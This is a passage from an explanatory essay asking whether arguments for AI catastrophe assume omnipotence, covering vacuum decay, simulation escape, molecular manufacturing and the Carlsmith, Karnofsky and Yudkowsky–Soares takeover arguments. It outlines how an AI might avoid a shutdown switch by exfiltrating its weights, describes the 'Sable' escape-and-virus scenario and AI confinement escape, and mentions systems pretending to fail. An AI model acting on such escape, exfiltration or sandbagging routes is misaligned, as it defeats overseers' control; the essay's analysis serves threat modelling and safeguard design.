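Physicists disagree about whether any technology could alter the constants of nature. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) invited 105 researchers to a survey for *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* and received 20 replies. On average, respondents put the probability that the vacuum is metastable at 45.6 per cent. Seven gave 70 per cent or more, mostly because the Standard Model predicts metastability. Another seven gave 10 per cent or less, and many of these suspected that the model is wrong at very high energies.

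The survey also asked whether, if the vacuum is metastable, "arbitrarily advanced technology" could reliably induce decay. The average answer was 18.8 per cent, but few answers were close to that. Eleven respondents answered zero and five answered between 90 and 100 per cent. The most common reason for zero was that decay would already have happened if anything could induce it. Strumia's calculations weaken this reason because they describe an arrangement that has probably never occurred naturally. The five who thought it likely argued that sufficiently advanced technology can do anything the laws of physics allow. This is nearly true by definition, and it leaves open how advanced the technology would have to be. Some researchers declined to take part because they feared the media would use the results to attack existing colliders, and Stone and colleagues suspect that the same fear may have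 lowered some answers.

Artificial vacuum decay is probably physically possible but difficult if the vacuum is metastable, and impossible for any intelligence if it is stable. A superintelligence might find out which is true sooner than people would. Unless it found a much easier method, it would still need an accelerator on an astronomical scale to trigger the decay, and people would have a long time to notice the construction. It would also need a goal that its own destruction would serve.

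### If the world is a program

According to the simulation hypothesis, the world we observe is a computation running on a machine in some other world. The best-known reason to take the hypothesis seriously is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 argument, which the podcast London Futurists summarises. If civilisations survive long enough to build realistic simulations, and choose to do so, there will be vast numbers of simulated civilisations, and ours is unlikely to be one of the few that arose naturally. The argument leaves open whether civilisations survive that long and whether they choose to build simulations.

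If the hypothesis is true, someone outside could edit the program, and someone inside might find and exploit an error in it. The second has happened in small simulations that people have written. Joel Lehman and colleagues collected examples in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), which covers software that generates random designs, keeps the ones that score best, varies them and repeats the process.

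Karl Sims used this method in the 1990s to evolve virtual creatures that swim. The program calculated their motion by the Euler method, which advances time in small steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each one. This works well for slow movements. For fast ones, it creates energy from nothing. Take a weight that bobs on a spring without friction. A real one would keep the same energy for ever, but the simplest version of the Euler method multiplies the energy at each step by

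1 + (ωh)²,

where ω measures how fast the weight bobs and h is the length of the step. If ωh is 0.1, the weight gains 1 per cent per step, and after 100 steps it has 2.7 times as much energy as it started with. If it bobs ten times as fast, its energy doubles at every step. Sims's program rewarded speed, and it ended up with creatures that twitched small parts of their bodies rapidly and shot through the water.

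In another case, the program saved computing time by using longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Evolution then favoured small bodies, because they were simulated so coarsely that they could benefit from the errors.

None of these creatures broke a law of physics. The computer's circuits obeyed the real laws throughout, and the creatures followed the program's rules exactly. But those rules differed from the behavior of the real water that Sims wanted to imitate, where an animal that twitched in the same way would gain no energy from it. The same kind of mismatch let the delivery drone fly too high when its altimeter was wrong. The creatures also didn't leave the simulation or gain any control over the computer.

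We could call something in our world an error in this sense only if we knew what the world was supposed to imitate. Suppose an AI found that a certain rapid vibration produces free energy every time, in every laboratory. As with the aircraft that hovers with its engines off, physicists would conclude that their equations were wrong. It would make no difference to an engineer whether the true law came from a programmer's shortcut. An exploit of this kind is therefore a special case of unknown physics, and an AI would have to discover it by experiment.

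Escaping from a simulation would be a bigger step. In *How to Escape From the Simulation* (2023), also known as "How to Hack the Simulation", Yampolskiy considers whether we could get out of a simulation, without assessing whether we live in one. Yampolskiy argues by analogy with AI containment, the attempt to confine an AI to a virtual environment, and reads the research on it as showing that no such confinement can hold in the long run. People in a simulation would also be intelligent agents in a virtual environment, so they should be able to escape, at least with the help of a superintelligence. Conversely, if nobody could escape from a simulation, it should be possible to build a secure container for an AI.

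The analogy is weakest on contact with the outside. A confined AI's owners want answers from it, so they have to read its output, and it can try to persuade or trick them. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *How to Escape From the Simulation* objects that nobody has considered a container that gets no input or feedback from the real world. Our world looks self-consistent and shows no sign of outside interference, so there may be nobody to persuade and no channel to attack. The objection also limits the reverse argument, because a container that is secure only when nothing gets out would be of little use to an AI's owners.

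Hackers also usually know a lot about the systems they attack. A buffer overflow, for instance, feeds a program more data than it has set aside room for, so the excess overwrites other parts of its memory. The attacker has to learn where the program stores its data and what lies next to it. The blog post *Hacking the simulation* (2019) considers such an attack on the universe and raises the questions of where the universe's integers are and what data types it uses. It also suggests overloading the system and catching a ball before anyone has thrown it. Sims's creatures needed no knowledge of the code, but a flaw was within their reach, and a program tried many bodies until some happened to exploit it. People inside a well-made simulation might have neither the code nor a flaw they could reach, and greater intelligence would not give them either.

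## Molecular manufacturing: a disputed power that would break no law

Writers on AI risk have often used molecular manufacturing, which needs no new physics, as an example of what a superintelligence could build. It means building things by moving reactive molecules to chosen positions so that they bond there. Ordinary chemistry mixes huge numbers of molecules and lets them collide at random. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare ordinary chemistry to shaking a bag of Lego bricks. Molecular manufacturing would be like placing each brick by hand.

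The engineer K. Eric Drexler outlined the idea in 1981 and made it famous with *Engines of Creation* (1986). His more technical *Nanosystems* (1992) describes a factory that would fit on a desk. Its smallest devices would join molecules into parts, and larger devices would join the parts into products, which could include another factory. If each factory could copy itself in an hour, one factory would become 1,024 after ten hours and about a billion after thirty, as long as energy and materials lasted.

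### Why it became the standard example

An AI that runs on other people's computers depends on them for electricity, chips and repairs. Self-copying factories would end that dependence, and an AI might get them mainly by thinking. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI designs proteins, persuades people to make them, and uses the proteins to build stronger machines. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) retells this as one way an AI might take over. Yudkowsky later called the final product "diamondoid bacteria" and presented it as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do.

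The case for the lower bound starts from biology. Algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and they can double in number in less than a day. Ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins in every cell, can follow instructions for an enormous range of structures. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that biology is far from the best possible. Weak forces hold most proteins in shape, whereas diamond has strong bonds throughout. Evolution also has trouble reaching designs that are useless until complete, which is no obstacle to an engineer. They illustrate this with a 1998 theoretical design by Robert Freitas for an artificial red blood cell that would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a real one of the same volume. They accept that this exact design might not work.

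Living cells are programmable, self-copying molecular machines, so such machines are possible. Cells are much weaker evidence that molecular machines could build with diamond, because they do their chemistry in water and mostly make softer materials. The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules, thought that molecular machines would not be able to build with diamond.

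### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

In his 2001 *Scientific American* article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, Smalley predicted that Drexler's robots would never arrive. He made two objections. First, a reaction involves several atoms around the one the robot is moving, so the robot would need a finger to control each of them, and fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit into the space. Second, the fingers would be sticky, because an atom would bond to the finger carrying it and the robot often couldn't let go.

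Drexler replied in an open letter, published with three further letters in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). He wrote that none of his designs had or needed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes assemble molecules precisely without them. A machine only has to position whole molecules, because the atoms inside a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours.

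Smalley took this to mean that the machines would contain enzymes. He objected that enzymes work only in water, and that biology cannot make a crystal of silicon, steel, or copper. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. They would move dry molecules on conveyors and avoid most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were needed. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, the designer could change the conditions or choose another target.

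In his last letter Smalley made a better objection. A robot arm can move in only a few directions, but the atoms in a reaction must follow a path through a space of many dimensions. Pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, he wrote, but usually not the one you want. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably this way.

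The letters could not settle how long the list is, because that depends on experiments nobody had done. The physicist Philip Moriarty, who works with the microscopes such experiments require, later said that Smalley had "misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis", the term for this kind of chemistry. But he also credited Smalley with other important criticisms, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*. In 2015 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, still found little consensus about whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, how to develop it, or when it might arrive.

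### From diamond to silicon

In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal investigated what had become of the research. In the early 2000s Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two theorists who built on Drexler's work, started a collaboration, hoping to have factories on the market by 2030. Nearly all of its work was theoretical. One study simulated a tool placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. titotal compares the task to gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to a wall, then ripping your hand away. In the simulation, the better of two tools failed to leave the carbon behind in four tries out of five. A later, more advanced simulation had it succeed every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

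Moriarty led the collaboration's only experimental team. He told titotal that the team had spent ten months on diamond and got only a few images, too blurred to show whether an atom was in the right place. They switched to silicon, which is easier to prepare and to image. titotal concluded that research on building with diamond was "fairly dead", and guessed that factories like those Drexler proposed were at least 60 years away at the current rate, if they were possible at all.

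The field was more active than that suggests. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of titotal's post knew of at least two private companies still working on it. In 2026 CBN Nano Technologies, of Ottawa, reported two sets of results on silicon, with Freitas and Merkle among the co-authors. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites, in a vacuum at 4 kelvin. The largest pattern contained 18 carbon atoms. The team also made a chain of four atoms by adding a second pair to one already in place. Building two such chains side by side took four steps, which succeeded 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent of the time, so the chance that all four succeed in a row is about 70 per cent.

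These results count against part of Smalley's last objection. The tool moved only towards the surface and away again, with no water and nothing like an enzyme, and it still produced the intended reaction most of the time. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that on bare silicon the same kind of tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and in a less predictable arrangement. Preparing the surface first made the reaction more reliable, and Drexler had recommended this sort of change in conditions.

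But the list of reliable reactions is still very short. The company can remove hydrogen or silicon atoms and add pairs of carbon atoms. The error rate is also far too high to build a machine. With a 93 per cent success rate per step, a hundred steps would all succeed about once in a thousand attempts. One of the gears in Drexler's designs has about 3,500 atoms. If a builder placed them two at a time and could not find and repair mistakes, it would need to fail no more than about once in 2,500 steps to have even a 50 per cent chance of making a perfect gear.

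Some commenters on LessWrong thought that titotal's post missed the point, because diamond machines were only an example of what an AI might do. They compared it to a warning that a saboteur will sink a ship, perhaps by blowing up the boilers. Showing that the boilers are safe would not prove that the ship is safe. Others replied that it should still make the warning a little less convincing, especially if the boilers were the favourite example of the saboteur's supporters. They are right, but the effect can be small. If there were ten independent ways to sink the ship, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, ruling out one would reduce the chance that at least one works from 89 to 87 per cent.

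### Do the laws of physics allow it?

Much of the argument about molecular manufacturing mixes three questions: whether physics permits the machine, whether an AI could design it by calculation, and how fast the AI could build it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, began to separate them in a reply to titotal.

They mostly agreed on the first question. Kokotajlo gave a 95 per cent chance that some arrangement of atoms would be a general-purpose, self-copying factory far more impressive than ordinary life, and 80 per cent if it had to be made of diamond-like material. titotal also gave more than a 95 per cent chance that something self-copying could improve on bacteria, but didn't know by how much. titotal gave the diamond version at most 10 per cent, reasoning that a single unworkable step would ruin the whole process and that simulations had already shown the tools might stick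 to one another.

No known law rules out such a factory. It would consume energy, give off heat and make mistakes, as cells do. But this doesn't prove that it could exist. A factory that copies itself needs a set of reactions that can make every one of its parts, and whether such a set exists for diamond depends on quantum mechanics in a way that nobody has worked out. If none exists, the diamond factory is physically impossible, even though no textbook law forbids it.

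A threat model should therefore assume that physics allows self-copying molecular machines that outdo bacteria in some ways. Whether physics allows a diamond factory that can build almost anything is an open question.

### Could an AI design it by calculation?

Yudkowsky and Soares write that working out this kind of engineering "seems mostly like a cognitive challenge". The relevant laws are known, so a powerful enough computer could in principle predict what every tool would do. But with one standard high-accuracy method, computing time grows as the seventh power of the size of the system, so twice as many atoms take 128 times as long. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about 2.7 times as many atoms in the same time. Chemists use faster approximations for larger systems, but these can be wrong when two outcomes are nearly equal in energy.

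The experiments in Ottawa include a case of this. When the tool pulls away, either its own bond to the carbon breaks or the carbon's bond to the surface does. The bond to the surface was calculated to be about half a per cent weaker, yet on the prepared surface the tool's bond nearly always broke instead. To remove silicon atoms, a different task, Blue and colleagues replaced one atom in the tool, which by their calculations made its bond to the carbon about 5 per cent stronger. They expected the tool to keep its carbon and pull a silicon atom out of the surface, and this happened in all 163 attempts. Calculation can therefore be a good guide for designs with a wide margin, which an AI could search for, though calculation would not have predicted Moriarty's blurred images.

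AI has made more progress with proteins. BindCraft, a program published in *Nature* in 2025, designs proteins that stick to a chosen target. When researchers tested its designs, between 10 and 100 per cent worked, depending on the target. In the same year the company Chai Discovery tested up to 20 AI-designed antibodies against each of 52 targets. About 16 per cent of the designs worked, and half of the targets had at least one success. If every design had an independent 16 per cent chance of working, 20 attempts would have produced at least one success for about 97 per cent of the targets. Some targets must therefore be much harder than others, and producing more designs may not help with those.

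The evidence is thinner for materials. Microsoft's MatterGen, also published in *Nature* in 2025, generates new crystals with requested properties. Its developers reported that they made one of them and measured its stiffness, which was within 20 per cent of the requested value.

Protein design works this well partly because the AI could learn from more than a hundred thousand structures of natural proteins, which biologists spent decades measuring. Molecular manufacturing has no comparable data. The success rates Cowie and colleagues report come from 351 attempts. Sticking to a target is also a much simpler job than working as one part of a factory.

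Suppose a factory needed 100 new kinds of part, and each design had a 50 per cent chance of working the first time. The chance that all 100 would work the first time is about one in 10³⁰. But if the AI could test each part separately and in parallel, and redesign only the failures, it would need about eight rounds of testing on average. Getting the parts to work together would take more rounds. It is reasonable to assume that a superintelligence would need far fewer experiments than people do, but not that it would need none.

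### How fast could an AI build it?

titotal's 60 years was a guess about human research. Kokotajlo was more interested in whether a million superintelligences could do it within a few years, and guessed that the chance was about 50 per cent. He admitted that he had more or less made the number up, and suspected that titotal had done the same.

titotal still expected them to fail, because experiments would hold them back. If the AIs relied on people in laboratories, the work would go at human speed, and a fully automated laboratory would probably take more than a few years to build. Kokotajlo replied that people would only have to act as the AIs' hands, and that with a whole country's help an automated laboratory might take a year or two. titotal doubted that a million AIs would cooperate, or that nobody in that country would warn the rest of the world. Much of this disagreement is therefore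 about politics. Kokotajlo agreed that the work would be significantly harder in secret.

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares list ways an AI could spend less time on experiments. It could run many quick, unreliable tests instead of one slow one, or build a device that works whichever of its theories is true. They point to the Human Genome Project, which was planned to take 15 years and finished only two years early, but they add that researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. A superintelligence might reach that stage much sooner, though it would still have to make the better equipment using whatever laboratories it began with.

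Copying would take little time compared with this. Even if a factory took ten hours to copy itself instead of one, a single factory would become a billion in less than two weeks. Nearly all the delay would come before the first factory worked, which is also when people would have the best chance of stopping it.

Past forecasts are a poor guide to how long that delay would be. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. In 2023 Moriarty told titotal that nobody had yet assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with these microscopes, but within three years the team in Ottawa was adding carbon atoms on top of one another. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* recommends forecasting more carefully, by defining one technology precisely and stating how many AIs there are and what equipment they control before estimating the time.

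It seems reasonable to assume that an AI working in secret with today's laboratories would need several years to build a molecular factory, and the AI might well fail. A threat model shouldn't rule out that many AIs with a government's open support and automated laboratories could build one in a year or two. Neither case justifies assuming that a superintelligence could have one within days of being switched on.

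## Do arguments for AI catastrophe assume omnipotence?

Stories in which an AI builds a molecular factory within days have led critics to complain that arguments for catastrophe depend on a machine with unlimited powers. Milton Mueller, who studies Internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes this charge in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. He traces fears of human extinction to three fallacies, one of which is the belief that a superior intelligence would be omnipotent.

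### Mueller's three fallacies

Mueller's three fallacies are beliefs that a person has to accept before fearing extinction. The first is that a machine can have general intelligence. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper* (2024), a summary of an earlier version by the group that Mueller directs, calls the idea of a machine with all-purpose intelligence like a person's fundamentally flawed. The second is that the machine would have its own motives, such as a wish to survive. Mueller calls this anthropomorphism, because people build machines and set their tasks. The third is that superior intelligence would give the machine unlimited power over physical resources and social institutions.

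If Mueller is right about any of the three, the fear of extinction loses its basis. A program without general abilities could not plan a takeover, one without motives would not try, and one without power would fail. The objection to general intelligence has become harder to defend, since by 2026 general-purpose models were proving theorems, rewriting large programs and finding security flaws. The objection to omnipotence is separate and would still matter if engineers built capable agents with goals. But it defeats the argument for catastrophe only if catastrophe would take unlimited power, and serious harm can take much less.

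### Knowing everything and being able to act

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that AI catastrophe scenarios assume something close to omniscience. An AI that wanted to remove every obstacle to its plan would first have to list them, including every living person as well as termites, rust, sunspots and nesting birds. It would then need a strategy for each obstacle, and the strategies would interfere with one another. For instance, replacing wood with metal because of termites creates a problem with rust. Heylighen compares this with chess, where about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns give 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, too many for any computer to examine.

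The arithmetic is correct, but chess programs have beaten the best human players since 1997 while examining a tiny fraction of those sequences. Heylighen accepts that language models avoid the problem by going straight to plausible next steps. An AI could plan a takeover the same way, without listing every obstacle, just as people built cities without such a list. Heylighen replies that a language model learns human values along with its sense of what is plausible, so it would not think of murderous steps. That may or may not be true, but it is a claim about an AI's motives rather than its abilities.

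Heylighen's point about information is more persuasive. No system can predict who will commit which crime and when, because nobody has data on everyone's feelings and circumstances. An AI learns nothing new about the outside world by rewriting its own code. Heylighen concludes that computation alone is unlikely to bring the "near-omniscient power" that the scenarios assume. Like the limits on prediction, missing information is mainly a problem for plans that need exact, long-range foresight.

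A machine also needs some means of acting. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) distinguishes capability, which is how well a system performs tasks, from power, which is "the ability to modify one's environment". The word "intelligence" often blurs the two. A chess program is far better at chess than any person, but it can only choose moves. People today have much the same brains as people 10,000 years ago but far more power, because they have inherited better tools and more knowledge.

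Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people should focus on limiting AI's power by restricting what each system can access and monitoring what it does. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of their view, people will spend a growing share of their time at work working with AI and controlling it.

The distinction between capability and power is useful, but capability is one of the ways to get power. A skilled fraudster starts with no access to a victim's bank account and gains full access. Companies also hand over power voluntarily, because an AI agent that can't open files, spend money or run code is of little use to them. Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that someone who predicts a takeover has to explain how the AI would get its power, and assuming omnipotence leaves that unexplained.

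### The god scenario

People can also start to assume this without endorsing it. In *The tyranny of the god scenario*, Wulfsohn (2018), who worked with the research group AI Impacts, describes how he kept thinking about a "god scenario" in which an intelligence explosion suddenly produces a machine with complete power over humanity. He would have put its probability well below 50 per cent, but outcomes in which AI progressed slowly or people kept control felt much less real to him.

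Wulfsohn blames several influences, including a liking for science fiction, the high value he placed on intelligence, and a job that had accustomed him to worrying about unlikely but serious threats. The scenario stopped dominating his thinking when his research on AI safety as a global public good led him to consider other possibilities in detail, though he still considers it possible.

This is one person's recollection, so it can't show how common the experience is. A commenter replied that most people who worked on existential risk from AI did not believe in an extreme version of the god scenario, and that most of the credible alternatives were also very dangerous. But if others think as Wulfsohn did, they may neglect safeguards that would work against a limited AI, because no safeguard works in the scenario they keep imagining.

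### What is wrong with assuming unlimited power

One simple safeguard is a switch that cuts the electricity to the data centre where an AI runs. Someone may object that a superintelligence would find a way round it. Engineers can investigate any specific way the objector names. But an objector who says only that a superintelligence would think of something is assuming that the AI can defeat any safeguard, which gives the engineers nothing to investigate.

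Specifying how an AI would avoid being switched off also shows where its plan could fail. To copy itself to other computers before anyone reaches the switch, the AI would have to get on to an outside network, obtain passwords or find a security flaw, send out its parameters, find enough suitable chips, and run on them without the owner noticing. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which would take about 22 hours to send at 100 megabits a second. If each of the five steps had an independent 80 per cent chance of success, all five would succeed about one time in three. The AI's chances would be better if it had other routes or a second try, but a failed attempt might alert someone. An omnipotent AI would face none of these difficulties, so anyone who assumes omnipotence will overlook the precaution of limiting how much data can leave the building.

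There is no evidence for an omnipotent AI. AI systems have done many things that experts expected to take much longer, and each success is a reason to expect more. But these systems all used chips, electricity, data and access that people had provided, so their successes are not evidence that an AI could do without those things.

No observation could refute the assumption of omnipotence either. If a system fails at a task, a believer can reply that it isn't intelligent enough yet, or that it is only pretending to fail. A system could indeed be pretending, but researchers can test that claim when it is about a particular system. For instance, they might train the system on a few examples of good work and see whether its score rises more than so little training could explain.

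It can be reasonable to assume that an adversary has one unlimited resource. Shannon's proof that the one-time pad is secure assumes an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power but without the key. An eavesdropper who could do anything at all could get the key and read the message, so no such proof would be possible.

### Do risk researchers make this assumption?

None of the best-known arguments for AI catastrophe includes the claim that an AI could change a law of physics or make a false theorem true. The closest ideas are Yampolskiy's interest in escaping from a simulation and Yudkowsky's expectation that a superintelligence would exploit effects nobody has noticed. In both cases the AI would still work within the actual laws, whatever they are. Genewein and colleagues, who expect that superintelligence could transform society several times over, accept limits from physics and logic.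 They add that some logically possible arrangements of matter may be impossible to build with finite space and energy.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* estimates one such limit, the number of stars a civilisation's probes could get to before the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 6 × 10¹⁸ stars, and at 99 per cent of the speed of light about 2 × 10²⁰. This limit would not apply to an omnipotent machine. The book also lists six "superpowers" that an AI might have: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Despite the name, people already have some skill at all of these except, perhaps, improving their own intelligence.

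*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* makes the same concession while defending the case for concern. The essay responds to Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. Both had argued that being good at one kind of thinking makes a mind worse at others, so a machine good at everything would lose to specialists. Kelly also asked what evidence shows that the limit of intelligence is far above human level.

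The essay grants that intelligence can't be infinite and that no mind can be best at everything. But a dangerous AI would only have to be better than people at the tasks that matter in a conflict. Human brains also have to meet requirements that have little to do with thinking, such as fitting through a birth canal, running on food and working through infections. An engineer who doesn't have to meet those requirements can use the freed resources to build a better thinker.

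The same essay also contains a good example of what critics object to. It admits that finding and refining raw materials could hold an AI back, because the physical world is slow, but then assumes that the AI gets what it needs "via some unspecified general villainy". The phrase is a joke, and the essay is openly about thinking rather than factories. But a reader who forgets the missing step will imagine an AI with unlimited materials.

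### Skill that looks like magic

Defenders of the risk arguments often reply that an AI could astonish people without breaking the laws of physics. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low*, a forum post, collects examples of astonishing things humans have done. Trevor Rainbolt guessed that a photograph of plain blue sky came from Indonesia. The artist Stephen Wiltshire drew New York on a 19-foot sheet after 20 minutes in a helicopter. The FBI negotiator Chris Voss talked two armed bank robbers into surrendering over the telephone. The drug trafficker Joaquín Guzmán, known as El Chapo, ran his business from prison, which the post presents as a warning to anyone who hopes to confine an AI.

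Commenters found ordinary explanations for most of these. Rainbolt's video shows his best guesses, and he has practised for years. Surrendering may well have been the robbers' best option once the police had surrounded them. Guzmán had suitcases of cash for bribing the guards and a brother running the business outside, and an AI in a sealed computer would start with neither.

Another commenter offered a case that fits better. Sergey Nechayev, a nineteenth-century Russian revolutionary, had no wealth in prison, but he won over his guards by talking to them and used them to contact a terrorist group outside. He never got out. According to the commenter, the group put its plot to kill the Tsar ahead of freeing him.

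The examples show that a confined agent can sometimes win over its guards, and that outsiders may badly underestimate a skill they don't have. They don't show that high intelligence brings all such skills at once. Defenders answer that an AI could combine them, because one system can learn from millions of experts, which no person can do. Today's models already know more subjects than any person does. Researchers can test, one skill at a time, whether models can also acquire every practical skill.

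### Carlsmith: six premises and a probability

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is probably the most careful statement of the argument. It gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The argument concerns AI systems that make plans, understand how gaining power would help them, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering, strategy or persuasion. Carlsmith says they need not be superintelligent. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) states the ability condition more modestly, as doing many important tasks "at or above human level".

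| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than harmful ones that look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
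| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith called the figure highly unstable and later raised it to more than 10 per cent.

If Carlsmith had assumed omnipotence, the probability of the premise that humanity loses power would be 100 per cent instead of 40, and the total risk would be about 13 per cent. Carlsmith evidently thinks that people would probably stop even AI systems that had already done a trillion dollars of damage. A reader who puts the chance of humanity losing power at 10 per cent gets a total of 1.3 per cent. Doubts about AI's power therefore reduce the estimated risk in proportion, but they don't reduce it to zero unless the reader is sure that humanity would keep power.

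### Karnofsky: winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that an AI wouldn't need to be cleverer than people to defeat them. He imagined a system about as capable as a skilled person working over the Internet. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so the chips that trained the first such system could then run many copies of it.

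Karnofsky relied on estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. If training takes about 10³⁰ operations and each copy needs 10¹⁴ a second, the same amount of computing could run

10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 300 million

copies for a year, where 3.15 × 10⁷ is the number of seconds in a year. That is several per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation through the Internet alone. They could earn money, steal it, break into computers, hire people and design weapons. He thinks we would be right to worry about them even though they have no bodies on Earth.

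The conclusion depends heavily on the training estimate. If the first such system took only 10²⁷ operations to train, the same calculation would give about 300,000 copies, which is the workforce of one very large company. More efficient training would bring the first system sooner but with fewer copies. But the difference might not last long. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which would turn 300,000 copies into 300 million in three years.

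Karnofsky's argument also requires the copies to work together against people. Identical copies might cooperate unusually well, since they start with the same goals and memories. They would also share blind spots, so a trick that exposed one might expose them all. At first, they would need people to do anything physical. None of this requires breaking a law of physics or mathematics, and the individual abilities are ordinary. Only the number of copies is extraordinary, and anyone can check whether there are enough chips to run that many.

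### Yudkowsky and Soares: near-certain defeat

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reaches a much stronger conclusion, that a superintelligence would have reasons to get rid of humanity and would win a conflict with it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers train today's AI systems rather than designing them piece by piece, so a system may end up with goals that nobody chose. They argue that almost none of those goals would be best achieved by keeping people alive, because people use resources that the AI could use and might build a rival to it.

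Only the last step is about power. The book illustrates it with a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes the control of the company that made it. Sable acquires money and computers, works through people who don't know whom they are serving, and releases an engineered virus. It leaves many people alive because it needs their labour until better machines replace them. Molecular manufacturing appears near the end. Each earlier stage uses an ability that some people or organisations already have, though none has ever combined them all so successfully.

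Yudkowsky and Soares present the story as one possibility among many. If one of its steps wouldn't work, they would expect the AI to have a better plan that people haven't thought of. Yudkowsky has often compared the situation to playing the best chess program, where an amateur can't predict the program's moves but can be sure of losing.

In chess, however, both players start with the same pieces. An AI would start without hands, property or legal rights, while people would control the power stations. Even a large handicap may not decide the result, since a version of the chess program Leela wins many fast games against strong players after starting without its queen. But unlike in Leela's games, nobody knows how large humanity's advantage over a superintelligence would be, or how quickly it would shrink.

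The charge of assuming omnipotence is closest to fair when made against Yudkowsky and Soares. They don't claim that an AI could break a law of physics or mathematics, but their near-certainty of catastrophe requires that some plan succeeds every time, whatever precautions people take, and no one can check plans that nobody has described. It is reasonable to believe that such plans may exist. Being almost sure that one will always succeed would require evidence about how often capable agents fail against prepared opponents.

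### Which powers the arguments need

| Power | Carlsmith | Karnofsky | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Useful | Essential | Useful |
| Thinking faster than people | Useful | Not needed | Useful |
| Hacking | One route to power | One route to money and chips | Important in the story |
| Persuasion | One route to power | Needed at about a human level | Important in the story |
| Production | Needed for permanent control | Needed for permanent control | Essential |
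| New physics | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| If the strongest power is missing | Without factories that run themselves, the AI must keep people at work | Without mass copying, the AIs are a small group of able workers | Without molecular manufacturing, the AI needs ordinary robots and more time |

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires an AI that can make things without human help, because after killing everyone it would have to keep its own power stations and chip factories running. An AI that couldn't do this would also destroy itself, which would be a reason not to kill everyone if it cared about surviving. Without molecular manufacturing, the AI would have to take the slower route of building ordinary robots, perhaps with help from people who don't see the danger. It could still cause human extinction, but it would depend on people for years, giving them more chances to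 notice and stop it.

Carlsmith's argument depends less on production, because people could permanently lose control without dying. A government that relied on AI for its army and economy might be unable to switch it off, even if people still worked in the factories. Karnofsky's argument is the easiest to weaken. Ten thousand AI copies, instead of 300 million, would be something like a large criminal gang, which can do great harm but probably couldn't defeat all of humanity.

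Copying is also the least disputed power in the table, since people copy software all the time. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI's copies can include everything it has learned, and that running them keeps getting cheaper. Even if the cost falls only fourfold each year, which is a cautious estimate, computing that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

For other powers, the evidence from 2026 is uneven. AI systems have found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the widely used Linux operating system that let someone with limited access to a computer gain much greater control of it. They have also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. In debating experiments, language models have been at least as persuasive as people, though changing someone's opinion about a policy is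 much easier than persuading them to commit treason. There is far less evidence that AI can run factories without people. Heylighen adds that, in early results, AI agents still do significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions. Given this evidence, it is reasonable to include hacking and fast software work in a scenario, while control of the physical economy is the least certain part.

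### A clever individual or a whole society

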